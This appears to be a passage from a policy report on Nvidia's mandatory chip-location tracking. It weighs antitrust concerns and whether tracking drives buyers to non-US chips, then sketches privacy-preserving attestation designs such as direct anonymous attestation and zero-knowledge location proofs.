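Nvidia's service cannot certify an AMD accelerator, so AMD would have to offer its own attestation and persuade regulators to accept it. Nobody has reported that Nvidia refuses to certify mixed systems to protect its sales. Its software licence does show an interest in keeping customers on its hardware. Since 2021, the terms for CUDA, the software layer most AI developers use to program Nvidia GPUs, have restricted efforts to translate CUDA programs to run on other companies' chips.

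### Competition inquiries

The US Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia's conduct since the Biden administration. The inquiry covers how the company sells chips and whether it pressured buyers, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Both questions bear directly on how Nvidia allocates chips. The department has not publicly accused Nvidia of anything, and its investigations can end without a case.

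France's competition authority is further along. It searched Nvidia's local offices in September 2023 and published a study in 2024 that warned of the AI industry's dependence on CUDA. Stanciuc's *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (2026) reports that the authority's chief investigator said in July 2026 that the inquiry was nearly finished. The authority does not appear to have announced a decision since. LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) adds that Nvidia's schemes for helping neoclouds buy its chips may expose it to a competition lawsuit.

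China's inquiry deals most directly with bundling. When its market regulator approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020, it barred Nvidia from making customers buy GPUs and network equipment together, and required the products to keep working with other companies' hardware. In September 2025, the regulator said it had found preliminary evidence that Nvidia had violated its commitments. It published no details and made the announcement during trade talks with Washington, so the finding is weak evidence of what Nvidia did. The conditions are still a useful model for preventing a vendor from refusing to certify rival equipment.

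None of these authorities is known to be examining Fleet Intelligence. If one opened an investigation, Nvidia could argue that the US government had pressed it to monitor its customers. That defence would be strong for the location check but weaker for the rest of the telemetry.

### Free, read-only and open

Nvidia's best reply is that Fleet Intelligence is free, has public code and can't change how a GPU runs. It is also useful, and the chief scientific officer of Lambda, an American AI cloud provider that tested it early, praised its warnings of failing hardware. The table shows how far each feature protects customers.

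| Possible abuse | Free of charge | Read-only | Open code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring compliant or loyal buyers | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Learning spare capacity and plans | No protection | No protection | Shows what leaves the server, but not how Nvidia uses it |
| Restricting resale and repair | No protection | The agent can't stop a resold or repaired GPU, but Nvidia can still refuse to certify it | Would reveal restrictions in the agent, but not on Nvidia's servers |
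| Refusing mixed or rival equipment | No protection | No protection | Would reveal a test for rival hardware in the agent, but not on Nvidia's servers |

None of the features fully prevents any of the four abuses. They were reasonable protections for an optional maintenance tool, whose users mainly needed to know that it wouldn't break anything or secretly collect data. A neocloud that has to use the tool also needs limits on what Nvidia does with the results. A contract could bar Nvidia's sales, allocation and investment staff from seeing those results, and this wouldn't weaken BIS audits.

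## Does mandatory tracking push buyers towards non-US chips?

There is no sign yet that mandatory tracking has pushed buyers towards non-US chips. China has moved quickly towards its own chips, but mostly because of American export bans and a Chinese industrial policy older than any tracking proposal. Buyers elsewhere who dislike tracking have few comparable non-US chips to choose from, and Nvidia's requirement is too recent for sales figures to show how they have reacted.

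### The claimed chain

Opponents of the Chip Security Act argue that tracking will make foreign buyers trust American chips less and look for other suppliers, so American companies will lose market share. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group, made this argument most fully in March 2026, in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. Flynn predicts that Chinese companies would market their products as "tracking-free", and that American allies would then have to choose between faster American technology and a Chinese option they might consider more private.

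For sales to fall, some buyers must object to tracking, and their objection must outweigh the speed, price and software of the American chips. A supplier outside the United States must also have chips to sell them. The loss is roughly

share of sales lost = *a* × *b* × *c*,

where *a* is the share of buyers who object, *b* is the share of those who object strongly enough to switch, and *c* is the share of those whom a non-US supplier can serve. If 40% object, a quarter of them would switch and rivals can supply half of those, American vendors lose 5% of their sales. These numbers are invented, but they show that widespread distrust can cost little if rivals have few chips to offer.

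At present *c* looks small. The H200, a chip from the generation before Blackwell, has capabilities Chinese alternatives have yet to match, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, partly compensates by connecting more chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei's 384-chip system did about 1.7 times as much computing as Nvidia's 72-chip system while using roughly four times the power. A Gulf buyer with cheap electricity might accept the extra power use, but a German buyer probably wouldn't.

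Huawei also has few chips to spare. It shipped 572,000 in China in the first half of 2026, and Chinese companies still want more computing power than they can get. If Huawei had exported a tenth of that number, it could have filled about three and a half clusters of 16,384 chips for the rest of the world.

The shortage of non-US chips may not last. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The research firm IDC counts more than 300,000 Huawei shipments in China in the first half of 2025, though the two figures may cover different products.

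Software also discourages switching, because a company that moves to Huawei has to adapt and retest programs written for Nvidia's CUDA. A neocloud's tenants choose their own software, so it could buy untracked chips and find that nobody wants to rent them.

A buyer who leaves Nvidia over foreign surveillance would still have to trust the new supplier not to track its chips. China's 2017 intelligence law requires Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work, and the Chinese government could order the country's chipmakers to add tracking. A foreign government would have little reason to trust a Chinese chipmaker's claim that its chips are tracking-free.

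### Lost trust or larger shipments?

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents Nvidia, AMD and other chip companies, argued in a statement on 3 March 2026 that rushing to legislate unproven security features "risks undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies" and would weaken efforts to export American AI technology. The statement includes no estimate of lost sales and no example of a customer threatening to leave. SIA's members would have to build these features, so they have reason to stress the drawbacks, though they also know their customers better than Congress does.

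TechNet, another trade group, raises concerns about foreign rules on data sovereignty. Those rules could affect sales even if buyers trusted American chips, because a hospital or bank can't buy equipment that would make it break local law.

Flynn calls allies' existing worries about American technology "unfounded" but thinks a mandate would make them worse. He also objects that the version of the bill before the House committee that month mentioned "workload verification methods", which might require companies to report what their customers were computing. This objection is stronger than his objection to location checks, since a buyer who would accept a location check might well refuse to disclose its workloads.

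Flynn objects to the government mandate but accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location themselves. Nvidia's requirement blurs this distinction because, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), Fleet Intelligence also supports BIS audits. In his Senate testimony on 3 December, Huang said that America is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology, and promoted Fleet Intelligence without mentioning any lost sales. Nvidia evidently thinks it can bear such losses, though it made the decision under heavy political pressure and may have feared losing its export licences more than losing sales.

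The bill's supporters expect tracking to increase exports. They argue that Washington could approve more and larger sales if it could confirm that chips had stayed with their approved buyers. The bill's text says that verification could allow more flexible controls and bring "streamlined and larger shipments" to more partners, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued in July 2025 that confidence that chips stay with approved buyers was essential to spreading American AI technology abroad.

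Six companies made the commercial version of this argument in a June 2026 letter to congressional leaders, predicting "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions", according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. One of them, GeoComply, sells location verification to streaming and betting companies. As NBC News points out, the signatories would probably profit from the bill, so their forecast deserves as much suspicion as SIA's.

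Washington's decisions so far partly back the supporters' argument. The November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain depended on security and reporting requirements, though diplomacy and investment promises also influenced them. A year later BIS tightened licensing for Malaysia, Singapore and several other countries, even though Fleet Intelligence was already available. It was still optional, so supporters can fairly reply that nobody had tried compulsory verification. The bill would not require Commerce to approve any additional sales.

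Both effects could be real. If distrust cost American vendors 5% of their foreign sales, new approvals would have to raise the remaining sales by

1 ÷ 0.95 − 1 ≈ 5.3%

to make up for it. The gains and losses could also fall on different countries. Malaysian buyers might get chips they couldn't otherwise have bought, while French buyers, who could already buy freely, would get only the monitoring.

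### China's turn away from Nvidia

China's effort to replace imported chips began long before the tracking debate. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and in 2015 its Made in China 2025 plan called for Chinese suppliers to provide 70% of core components and basic materials by 2025. The US banned exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) quotes an Associated Press interview in which Huang said Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls.

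Chip tracking became an issue in 2025, when members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May and China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July over alleged tracking and shutdown functions in the H20. In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China. In November, according to Reuters, Beijing ordered new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed.

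The US government, meanwhile, was becoming more willing to allow chip sales to China. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to H200 exports to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the proceeds, and by May 2026 about ten companies had licences, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Kessler pressed BIS staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

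Few chips arrived because Beijing required approval for each purchase. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July. That month Chinese officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favour Chinese chips for inference. By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. Regulators wanted the companies to keep most of their allowances, up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland.

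By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products, which include the H200, to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October. She gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

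Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to IDC figures in 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Chinese makers have filled much of the gap, and nine of the eleven that IDC follows shipped more than a year earlier. Nvidia's market share was 34%, compared with 28% for Huawei, 7% for Alibaba's chip unit and 5% for Cambricon.

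These figures imply that Nvidia's half-year shipments fell by about 530,000 chips, from roughly 1.2 million, while Huawei's rose by at most 270,000, about half as many. The figures are also hard to reconcile with Huang's statement to investors that Nvidia's share in China had fallen from 95% to zero. Huang may have meant only the most advanced chips, and IDC doesn't say which products make up the 34%. Either way, chip counts are better evidence of a vendor's lost market than the vendor's own account.

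### Was it tracking, the bans or industrial policy?

Tracking can't have started China's move towards its own chips, because the fund, the 70% target and the American ban all came years before the bill. Huang blamed the export controls for Nvidia's loss of its Chinese business, though he would have had good reason to mention tracking fears if they had caused it. *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* also reports that Washington's controls stalled sales first, and that Beijing had begun promoting local chips by the time Trump relaxed them.

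Security fears could have had an independent effect from August 2025 onwards, but Beijing's later decisions look more like industrial policy. A tracked chip reveals its location whether it is training a model or serving users, so officials worried mainly about tracking would have little reason to allow H200s for training but discourage them for serving users. The distinction makes sense if officials wanted to protect sales of Chinese chips where these were good enough and import Nvidia's where they weren't.

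Chinese buyers don't seem to have been put off either. By the end of October 2026, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 5500, at a list price of over $35 billion. These orders suggest that the companies worry more about a shortage of computing than about American tracking.

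The tracking dispute most plausibly served as a public justification. It gave Chinese officials a security argument against purchases they already wanted to discourage, and it may have persuaded some state-owned companies. Reuters attributes the import limits to a broader worry about dependence on American technology. The sudden ban on H20 sales in April 2025 had given Beijing much stronger grounds for that worry than the tracking bill, which Congress hadn't passed.

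Other countries may react differently, because few governments decide which chips private companies may import and fewer still have a domestic supplier to protect.

### Buyers in the Gulf, Asia and Europe

ITI's president, Oxman (2026), cites a July 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei was seeking customers for its AI chips in the Middle East and Southeast Asia. According to Bloomberg, Huawei was offering a few thousand chips of an older model to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not completed any of the deals. These offers are much weaker evidence that buyers are turning to non-US chips than completed sales would be.

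The large Gulf orders have gone to American companies. Humain diversified in 2025 by signing agreements with AMD and Qualcomm as well as Nvidia. Gulf buyers who object to Nvidia's monitoring terms could therefore switch to another American supplier, and the United States would lose no business.

In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that a project would use 3,000 Huawei chips, but the government withdrew the statement almost immediately. Days earlier, BIS had warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere could break American export rules. The warning makes it harder to test whether tracking pushes buyers towards non-US chips, because foreign buyers who don't choose Huawei may be afraid of American penalties rather than content with American chips.

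India buys mostly American chips and has kept Huawei out of its 5G networks, so Huawei is unlikely to gain customers there from mandatory tracking. Of the first 18,693 processors that the government's IndiaAI programme lined up in January 2025, 14,376 (about 77%) were Nvidia H100s or H200s. The government wants an Indian GPU by around the end of the decade, so buyers who dislike tracking in 2026 don't yet have one to switch to.

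European governments talk most about reducing dependence on American technology, but their supercomputers still rely on American chips. JUPITER, which Germany opened in September 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Its planned French counterpart, Alice Recoque, will use AMD accelerators. European firms such as Axelera design AI chips, but mainly for running trained models, and none yet offers chips that could replace those in a large training cluster.

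Some buyers are also moving to chips that cloud companies design for themselves, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. A German company that switches from Nvidia chips to rented TPUs still depends on an American supplier. The switch would reduce Nvidia's market share, but it would not be evidence that buyers are leaving American technology.

Nearly all of these orders came before Nvidia's November requirement, so they can't show how buyers will respond to monitoring they can't refuse. They do show that buyers had few alternatives and that a widely reported tracking bill did not stop them ordering American chips. No customer is publicly known to have cancelled an Nvidia order because of Fleet Intelligence, but the requirement was less than a week old in early December.

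### US technology sales after Snowden

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting data from American internet companies. Analysts soon predicted heavy losses for American cloud providers. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that they would lose $21.5–35 billion between 2014 and 2016. For the lower figure he assumed that they would lose about 10% of the foreign market to competitors, and for the higher one 20%. He relied partly on an industry survey in which 10% of respondents outside the United States had cancelled a project with an American provider. James Staten of the research firm Forrester thought the damage could reach $180 billion if customers turned against hosted services generally.

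American cloud companies grew rapidly instead. Revenue at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest, rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. It totaled about $24.7 billion from 2014 to 2016, less than the upper end of Castro's estimate of the industry's losses. The comparison is rough because Castro's estimate covered many services that AWS didn't sell.

Sales might have grown faster without the revelations, so market share is a better test of harm than growth. Synergy Research Group found that European providers' share of their own cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. These figures start four years after the revelations, but the fall would be surprising if distrust had caused a lasting move to local suppliers.

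Many cloud buyers said they cared about surveillance, but few would pay much to avoid it when Microsoft gave them the option. In September 2016 Microsoft opened a German cloud in which Deutsche Telekom, as trustee, controlled access to customers' data, so that Microsoft could not easily hand the data to the American government. The service cost more and had fewer features than Microsoft's ordinary cloud. Demand was limited, and Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in 2018.

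Equipment sales suffered more, at least in China. In the quarter to October 2013, Cisco's orders fell by 18% in China, 25% in Brazil and 30% in Russia. Cisco's executives mostly blamed weak economies, though they acknowledged that the NSA affair had made Chinese customers hesitate. Reuters later reported that the Chinese central government's list of approved purchases had included 60 Cisco products in 2012 and none by late 2014. Chinese buyers could turn to Huawei, which made competing equipment.

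The Snowden case suggests that a government buying AI chips may use a surveillance scandal as grounds to change its purchases if it has a domestic supplier, while most private buyers keep buying the better product. But Snowden revealed secret collection, which companies could blame on others, whereas chip tracking would be a published condition of sale. Buyers might find that less alarming or harder to ignore.

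### American satellites after 1999

US satellite controls are the usual example of an export rule that helped foreign competitors. After investigations into American companies' help for Chinese rocket makers, Congress moved commercial satellites under the State Department's stricter arms-export rules (ITAR), effective March 1999. By one widely quoted industry count, the American share of the world commercial satellite market fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005.

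The Aerospace Industries Association estimated in 2012 that American manufacturers had lost $21 billion in revenue between 1999 and 2009, about $2 billion a year. In a 2007 survey by the Commerce Department and the Air Force, companies attributed only $2.35 billion of lost foreign sales to export controls between 2003 and 2006, or about $590 million a year. Even this lower figure depends on companies correctly identifying why they lost a sale, and they had a reason to blame the rules.

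The fall in market share also has other explanations. The 73% figure dates from four years before the rules changed, so some of the decline may have happened before then. Demand for satellites collapsed with the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s, and European manufacturers had merged into stronger competitors. The new rules probably added to the decline, since buyers faced long waits for licences, but nobody has cleanly separated their effect from that of the other causes.

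One part of this history closely resembles Flynn's prediction. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space sold satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning that they contained no parts subject to American export controls and could be launched on Chinese rockets, as several were. So customers who wanted to avoid American rules were willing to buy satellites marketed this way. But the label was wrong, because an American supplier, Aeroflex, had sold controlled components for such satellites without the required licences. Aeroflex agreed to an $8 million settlement in 2013.

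European satellites were about as good as American ones, so buyers gave up little by switching. Foreign AI chips are not yet comparable, so US chipmakers are unlikely to lose customers in the same way in the next year or two. Such a loss becomes more plausible if Huawei catches up and can make enough chips for export. The satellite rules also slowed sales directly, whereas tracking might speed them up if Washington approved exports faster in return.

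### How sales data could isolate the effect of tracking

A fall in Nvidia's foreign sales after November 2026 would be weak evidence by itself that tracking had driven buyers away. The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November, less than two weeks before the tracking announcement. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* (2026) reports that Nvidia tightened its sales restrictions and its tracking together. Unsold servers had also begun to appear, and rental prices were falling. Each of these changes could reduce orders even if no buyer minded being tracked.

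Early results will also be hard to interpret because large customers order chips months before delivery. Nvidia's revenue for early 2027 will mostly reflect decisions made before the announcement. New orders and cancellations would show a reaction sooner.

A better test would compare foreign neoclouds, which must use Fleet Intelligence, with similar buyers that don't have to. There are several possible comparisons, each with a different weakness.

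| Foreign neoclouds compared with | What the comparison removes | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| American neoclouds | Changes in world demand and chip prices | Export rules that affect only foreign buyers |
| Foreign companies that run their own Nvidia chips | Most national politics and licensing rules | The remote-access rule, which mainly affects companies that rent out computing |
| The same neoclouds before the requirement | Lasting differences between buyers | Anything else that changed at the same time |

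The second comparison is the most useful if it leaves out neoclouds with Chinese tenants and countries where BIS has just tightened licensing. Suppose that Nvidia's share of the AI chips European neoclouds buy falls from 90% to 82% in a year, while its share among European companies that run their own chips falls from 88% to 85%. The estimated effect of tracking is then

(82 − 90) − (85 − 88) = −5 percentage points.

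Researchers would next need to find out which vendors gained those five points. If four went to AMD and one to Huawei, tracking would have reduced Nvidia's share by five points but American vendors' combined share by only one. Researchers would also need to check that the two groups' purchases had followed similar trends before November 2026.

Resale prices might give an earlier sign that buyers are avoiding tracking. Nvidia supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so honest buyers who strongly disliked tracking would pay relatively more for older H200s. But smugglers would want H200s too, so a price increase would not show which group caused it.

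If the Chip Security Act passes, it would also cover AMD, so a neocloud could no longer avoid tracking by switching to another American supplier. But the June draft would let Commerce choose different methods for different regions. If Commerce required live pings in some countries and yearly inventories in others, researchers could compare sales in otherwise similar markets to learn whether buyers object to the pings or to any American oversight.

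## How little information could a working system collect?

A working system could work with only one signed yes-or-no answer per chip per week. The verifier could count the answers without knowing which chip sent each one. Cryptographers have had most of the necessary methods for about twenty years, but nobody is known to have built them into an AI chip. Full anonymity would also make it harder to find out who last held a missing chip. A simpler design, which keeps the chip's identifier but discards its location, avoids most of that difficulty and could probably be ready sooner.

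### The smallest useful record

IAPS separates two problems that a location check might solve. The first is finding any chip anywhere, which would help with uses such as detecting large clusters. The second is only confirming that chips are not in restricted countries, which needs much less data. IAPS thinks a solution to the second is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible, while the first still has unresolved difficulties.

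Suppose that BIS has licensed the export of 10,000 chips and wants to know whether they are all still outside the countries they may not enter. It needs to know that

- each reply came from a genuine chip covered by the licence;
- the reply is recent;
- the chip was outside the restricted countries;
- no chip replied twice under different names.

This list excludes coordinates, street addresses, firmware versions and power readings. The verifier may need some of them briefly to work out the answer, but it doesn't have to keep them. The smallest record is one line for the whole licence, such as "9,950 of 10,000 chips confirmed this week".

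An official who read that line would want to know who had the other 50 chips. Finding out would require buyers' names, but only for the missing chips. A registry could store the names separately from the weekly answers and combine the two only when there was something to investigate.

### Four designs

| Design | What the verifier keeps for each chip | What the records reveal | How quickly can BIS find a missing chip's last buyer? |
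|---|---|---|---|
| Full telemetry | Identifier, network details and regular operating readings | Size, sites and much of the operator's business | At once, if the registry is current |
| Identifier with location | Identifier, date and estimated position | Size of the fleet, moves and probable sales | At once, if the registry is current |
| Identifier with a yes-or-no answer | Identifier, date and "yes" | Size of the fleet and when each chip stopped replying | At once, if the registry is current |
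| Anonymous yes-or-no answer | A code that changes every week, and "yes" | Number of chips in the group | After further inquiries |

The full-telemetry design is roughly what Fleet Intelligence does. At the default rate of Nvidia's agent, one export a minute, 10,000 chips would send

10,000 × 60 × 24 × 7 ≈ 101 million sets of readings a week.

Each of the other designs needs 10,000 short records.

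Most of the privacy gain comes from dropping telemetry and location. Records that contain only chip identifiers and a "yes" from the location check still reveal how many chips an operator has, but BIS and Nvidia often know that from the sale. IAPS describes a similar check that mobile networks already use, in which a phone sends its permanent identification number and the network compares it with a list of stolen phones. The weakness of recording only a "yes" is that the verifier first calculates the chip's distance from each landmark server, so the owner has to trust the verifier to delete the distances.

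### An attestation that can answer only one question

The CAIS Action Fund writes that the "sole function" of ping software would be to confirm a chip's approximate region, but a later update could add fields to the reply. Limited-purpose attestation would build the limit into the chip. It could work as follows:

1. The verifier sends a random number of fixed length, with the number of the week and of the rule to check, such as "outside the restricted countries".
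2. The chip rejects a request that has any other length or contains any other field.
3. The chip's firmware fills in a fixed form containing the random number, the week, the rule, and "yes" or "cannot confirm".
4. The chip signs the form with a key that it uses for nothing else.
5. The verifier checks the signature and that the random number is the one it sent.

The fixed form matters because any free space could carry other data. A 32-byte "reserved" field, for example, could hold a GPU's average utilisation for each day of the week. A fixed form also lets an operator set its own firewall to check every outgoing message and block any that doesn't fit.

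The separate key also protects the owner from a dishonest verifier. If a chip used one key for every purpose, the verifier might send a "random number" that was actually a statement for the chip to sign. Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), the small security chips in most PCs and servers, already have restricted keys that cannot sign outside data made to look like the module's own statements. A separate key also prevents anyone from using the public key to match a location record with the attestations that the chip gives its customers.

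An owner can't confirm all this by reading the public code of Nvidia's agent, because the signing would happen in the GPU's firmware. The owner, or an auditor it trusts, would need to inspect the source code of the signing routine and the rules on which software may use the key. They would also need to compile the code themselves and get exactly the same file that the chip runs, because Nvidia could otherwise install a different program from the one it published.

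Even then, malicious firmware could hide data in the signature itself. Many signature methods use a fresh random number each time, and the firmware could set that number to encode a few bytes. Some methods prevent this by allowing only one valid signature for each message and key. Anonymous signatures can't do the same because they need randomness to look different each time. Cryptographers have proposed versions in which the server adds its own randomness, so that the chip alone can't determine the result.

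### Proving membership without giving a name

In 2004, Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published direct anonymous attestation (DAA), which lets a device prove that it belongs to a group of genuine devices without revealing which one it is. *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (2020) explains that the TPM standard had previously relied on an outside authority to vouch for each device. That authority knew which device it was vouching for and could tell the verifier.

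DAA has two stages. In the first, called joining, the chip creates a secret number inside itself. An issuer, probably the chipmaker, uses the device key to check that the chip is genuine, then certifies the secret without seeing it. This happens once, perhaps at the factory.

The second stage, signing, takes place at every check. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip replies with a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a secret and a valid certificate for that secret. The proof reveals nothing else. The chip has to disguise its certificate afresh each time. If it sent the same certificate twice, the two sessions would be "trivially linkable", according to *A method for unbounded verification of privacy-type properties* (2017).

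*Scrappy* (2023) points out that in DAA even the issuer can't match a signature to the chip that made it. DAA also gives owners some protection against false accusations. *Securing Soft IP Cores in FPGA based Reconfigurable Mobile Heterogeneous Systems* (2019) lists "non-frameability" among DAA's properties, meaning nobody can forge a signature that appears to come from the same device as an honest signature.

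Manufacturers have shipped DAA in very large numbers, which is unusual for a privacy proposal. It has been in the TPM standard since version 1.2, and Intel said in 2016 that it had shipped more than 2.4 billion keys for its own variant, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID). But Intel shut down its EPID attestation service for protected software on 2 April 2025, and its recent products support only ordinary signatures for attestation. Its third-generation Xeon server processors could not use EPID attestation.

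Intel's stated reason was that many of the older products had reached the end of their service life. The newer method also lets customers run attestation services on their own premises. Data-centre operators may have found that more useful than anonymity, since they know which machines they own. They could come to want anonymity if a foreign government became the verifier, but Intel's decision suggests that a vendor may drop an anonymous system if few customers ask for it.

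Anonymous attestation schemes, and the methods used to analyse them, have also had flaws. *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)* (Smyth, Ryan and Chen, 2007) showed how corrupt administrators could exploit a weakness in the original scheme to violate users' privacy. *Anonymous attestation with user-controlled linkability* (Bernhard, Fuchsbauer and colleagues) found that the usual ways of analysing DAA could classify insecure protocols as secure. A version for AI chips would need new expert review, even if it were based on the standard.

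### A code that lasts one week

Perfect anonymity would make counting impossible, because one chip could reply 50 times and pass for 50 chips. DAA solves this with a basename, a label that controls which signatures a verifier can link. If the label is the week, each chip's code is

code = H(week)^s,

where *s* is the chip's secret and H is a public function that turns the label into a number. The calculation takes place in a kind of arithmetic where working backwards from the code to *s* is impractical. *Trollthrottle* (2020), which proposes DAA as a way to limit fake online comments, describes codes of this form.

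As a toy example, suppose all results are remainders after division by 23, H gives 2 for the first week and 3 for the second, and two chips have the secrets 6 and 5.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip with secret 6 | 2⁶ = 64, remainder 18 | 3⁶ = 729, remainder 16 |
| Chip with secret 5 | 2⁵ = 32, remainder 9 | 3⁵ = 243, remainder 13 |

If the first chip replies twice in week 1, the verifier sees 18 both times and counts the chip once. In week 2 it sees 16 and 13 and can't tell which came from the chip that sent 18 the week before. Anyone could try every secret with numbers this small, so real systems use numbers of about 75 digits or more.

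If the verifier chooses the label, it could track each chip by sending "week 1" every week, because the chip would return the same code each time. The chip should therefore accept only labels in the standard form and refuse any week earlier than the last one it signed for. The operator's firewall can also check the label against the calendar. *Preventing Attacks on Anonymous Data Collection* (2018) uses the fact that a repeated label produces the same code in DAA to limit how many anonymous reports each user can submit.

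A chip's physical fingerprint could undo this protection. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel recognised individual GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. A weekly reply on a fixed form presumably contains too little to fingerprint a chip, but a system that also ran performance tests could in effect give each chip a permanent identifier.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of location

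A zero-knowledge proof of location shows that a hidden position lies inside a permitted area. An operator could convince BIS that a chip was in one of 40 listed countries without revealing which one. A simple version of the proof divides the map into squares, marks each one permitted or forbidden, and proves that the chip's square is permitted.

In *Spatial Discretization for Fine-Grain Zone Checks with STARKs*, Lee and Lee (2025) measured the trade-off between accuracy and computing time, using 1,052 zones in a four-square-kilometre part of Beijing. Their test was severe, because a point counted as correct only if the answer was right for every zone. On a 16 × 16 grid, marking each square by whether a zone covered most of it gave correct results for about 1% of test points. Storing the distance to each zone's boundary instead raised this to about 61%, and checking a proof took only 1.4 times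 as long. Finer grids improved accuracy but made proofs much slower to produce.

A chip-tracking map could be far simpler if it used larger squares. Pings are accurate to about 20 miles at best, so squares much less than 20 miles wide would add cost without locating chips more precisely. The system could mark squares that touch a restricted border as "cannot confirm" and have inspectors check the few data centres inside them.

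Proving that a device is near a place takes little computing. In *Search-Bound Proximity Proofs* (2026), mobile devices took 42–125 milliseconds to produce each proof. If AI servers took the same time, 10,000 proofs a week would require at most about 21 minutes of computing in total.

Those milliseconds would still ruin a ping if the chip produced the proof while the clock was running. A delay of 42 milliseconds adds

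200 km/ms × 42 ms ÷ 2 = 4,200 km

to the chip's possible distance. The chip would have to send a quick signed reply first and produce the proof afterwards. The proof must then refer to that particular reply and challenge, or somebody could reuse it in another setting. According to *Context-Binding Gaps in Stateful Zero-Knowledge Proximity Proofs* (2026), earlier work on location proofs concentrated on anonymity and on how to issue the proofs, and paid less attention to tying them to the application that relies on them.

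These proofs also can't show that the hidden position is true, only that someone did the arithmetic on it correctly. A false position would pass just as easily, so someone trustworthy has to measure the chip's position. A landmark server could time the chip's responses and give the chip's owner a signed receipt. The owner could then prove to the verifier that the receipt satisfied the rule without showing it. The verifier would have to trust the server to be honest, and the owner would have to trust it not to share its copy.

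*Private Proofs of When and Where* (Girish, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) combines the measurement and the proof. It mentions showing that a GPU is inside a US data centre as a possible use. In this method, a device sends encrypted replies timed as if it were at every possible place, so the timing doesn't reveal its location. The device later proves that one of the genuine replies came from the permitted area.

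Their paper also describes the assumptions such a system requires. With ordinary signals and no trusted hardware, several devices working together can always defeat a position check. Quantum communication can prevent this, but only if the quantum entanglement those devices share is limited. A version that uses only ordinary signals is secure against a single dishonest device. The privacy guarantee assumes that verifiers follow the rules, though they may study everything they receive.

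If the owner and the verifier both trust the chip's firmware, they don't need a zero-knowledge proof of location. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip with a guarantee processor could contact a landmark server without identifying itself, work out its own position and attest only that it is "in an allowable area". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that a chip that knew its own position could also restrict itself in a forbidden country. It would then not have to report to anybody, which would make this the most private arrangement for the owner, but also the closest to a kill switch.

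### A weekly check of 10,000 chips

Suppose five companies have each bought 2,000 chips under BIS licences. The following illustrative protocol combines a limited-purpose key, DAA and weekly codes. No vendor has announced anything like it.

1. Before shipment, the maker enrols each chip in a group for its buyer. The registry records the serial number and the buyer.
2. At a random time each week, the chip creates a one-use key and exchanges timed messages with several landmark servers. Each server signs a receipt stating how far away the holder of that key could be.
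3. The chip's firmware compares the receipts with the list of restricted countries. If every place the chip could be is permitted, it fills in "yes" on the fixed form.
4. The chip adds its weekly code and signs the form anonymously as a member of its buyer's group. It leaves out the receipts and the one-use key.
5. The operator's firewall checks the form, waits a few hours and sends it in encrypted form through a relay, which hides the operator's network address from the verifier.
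6. The verifier checks the signature, ignores repeated codes and counts. After four weeks it deletes the codes and keeps only the totals.

The workload is light, since 10,000 answers spread over a week come to about one a minute.

| Party | What it learns | What it doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
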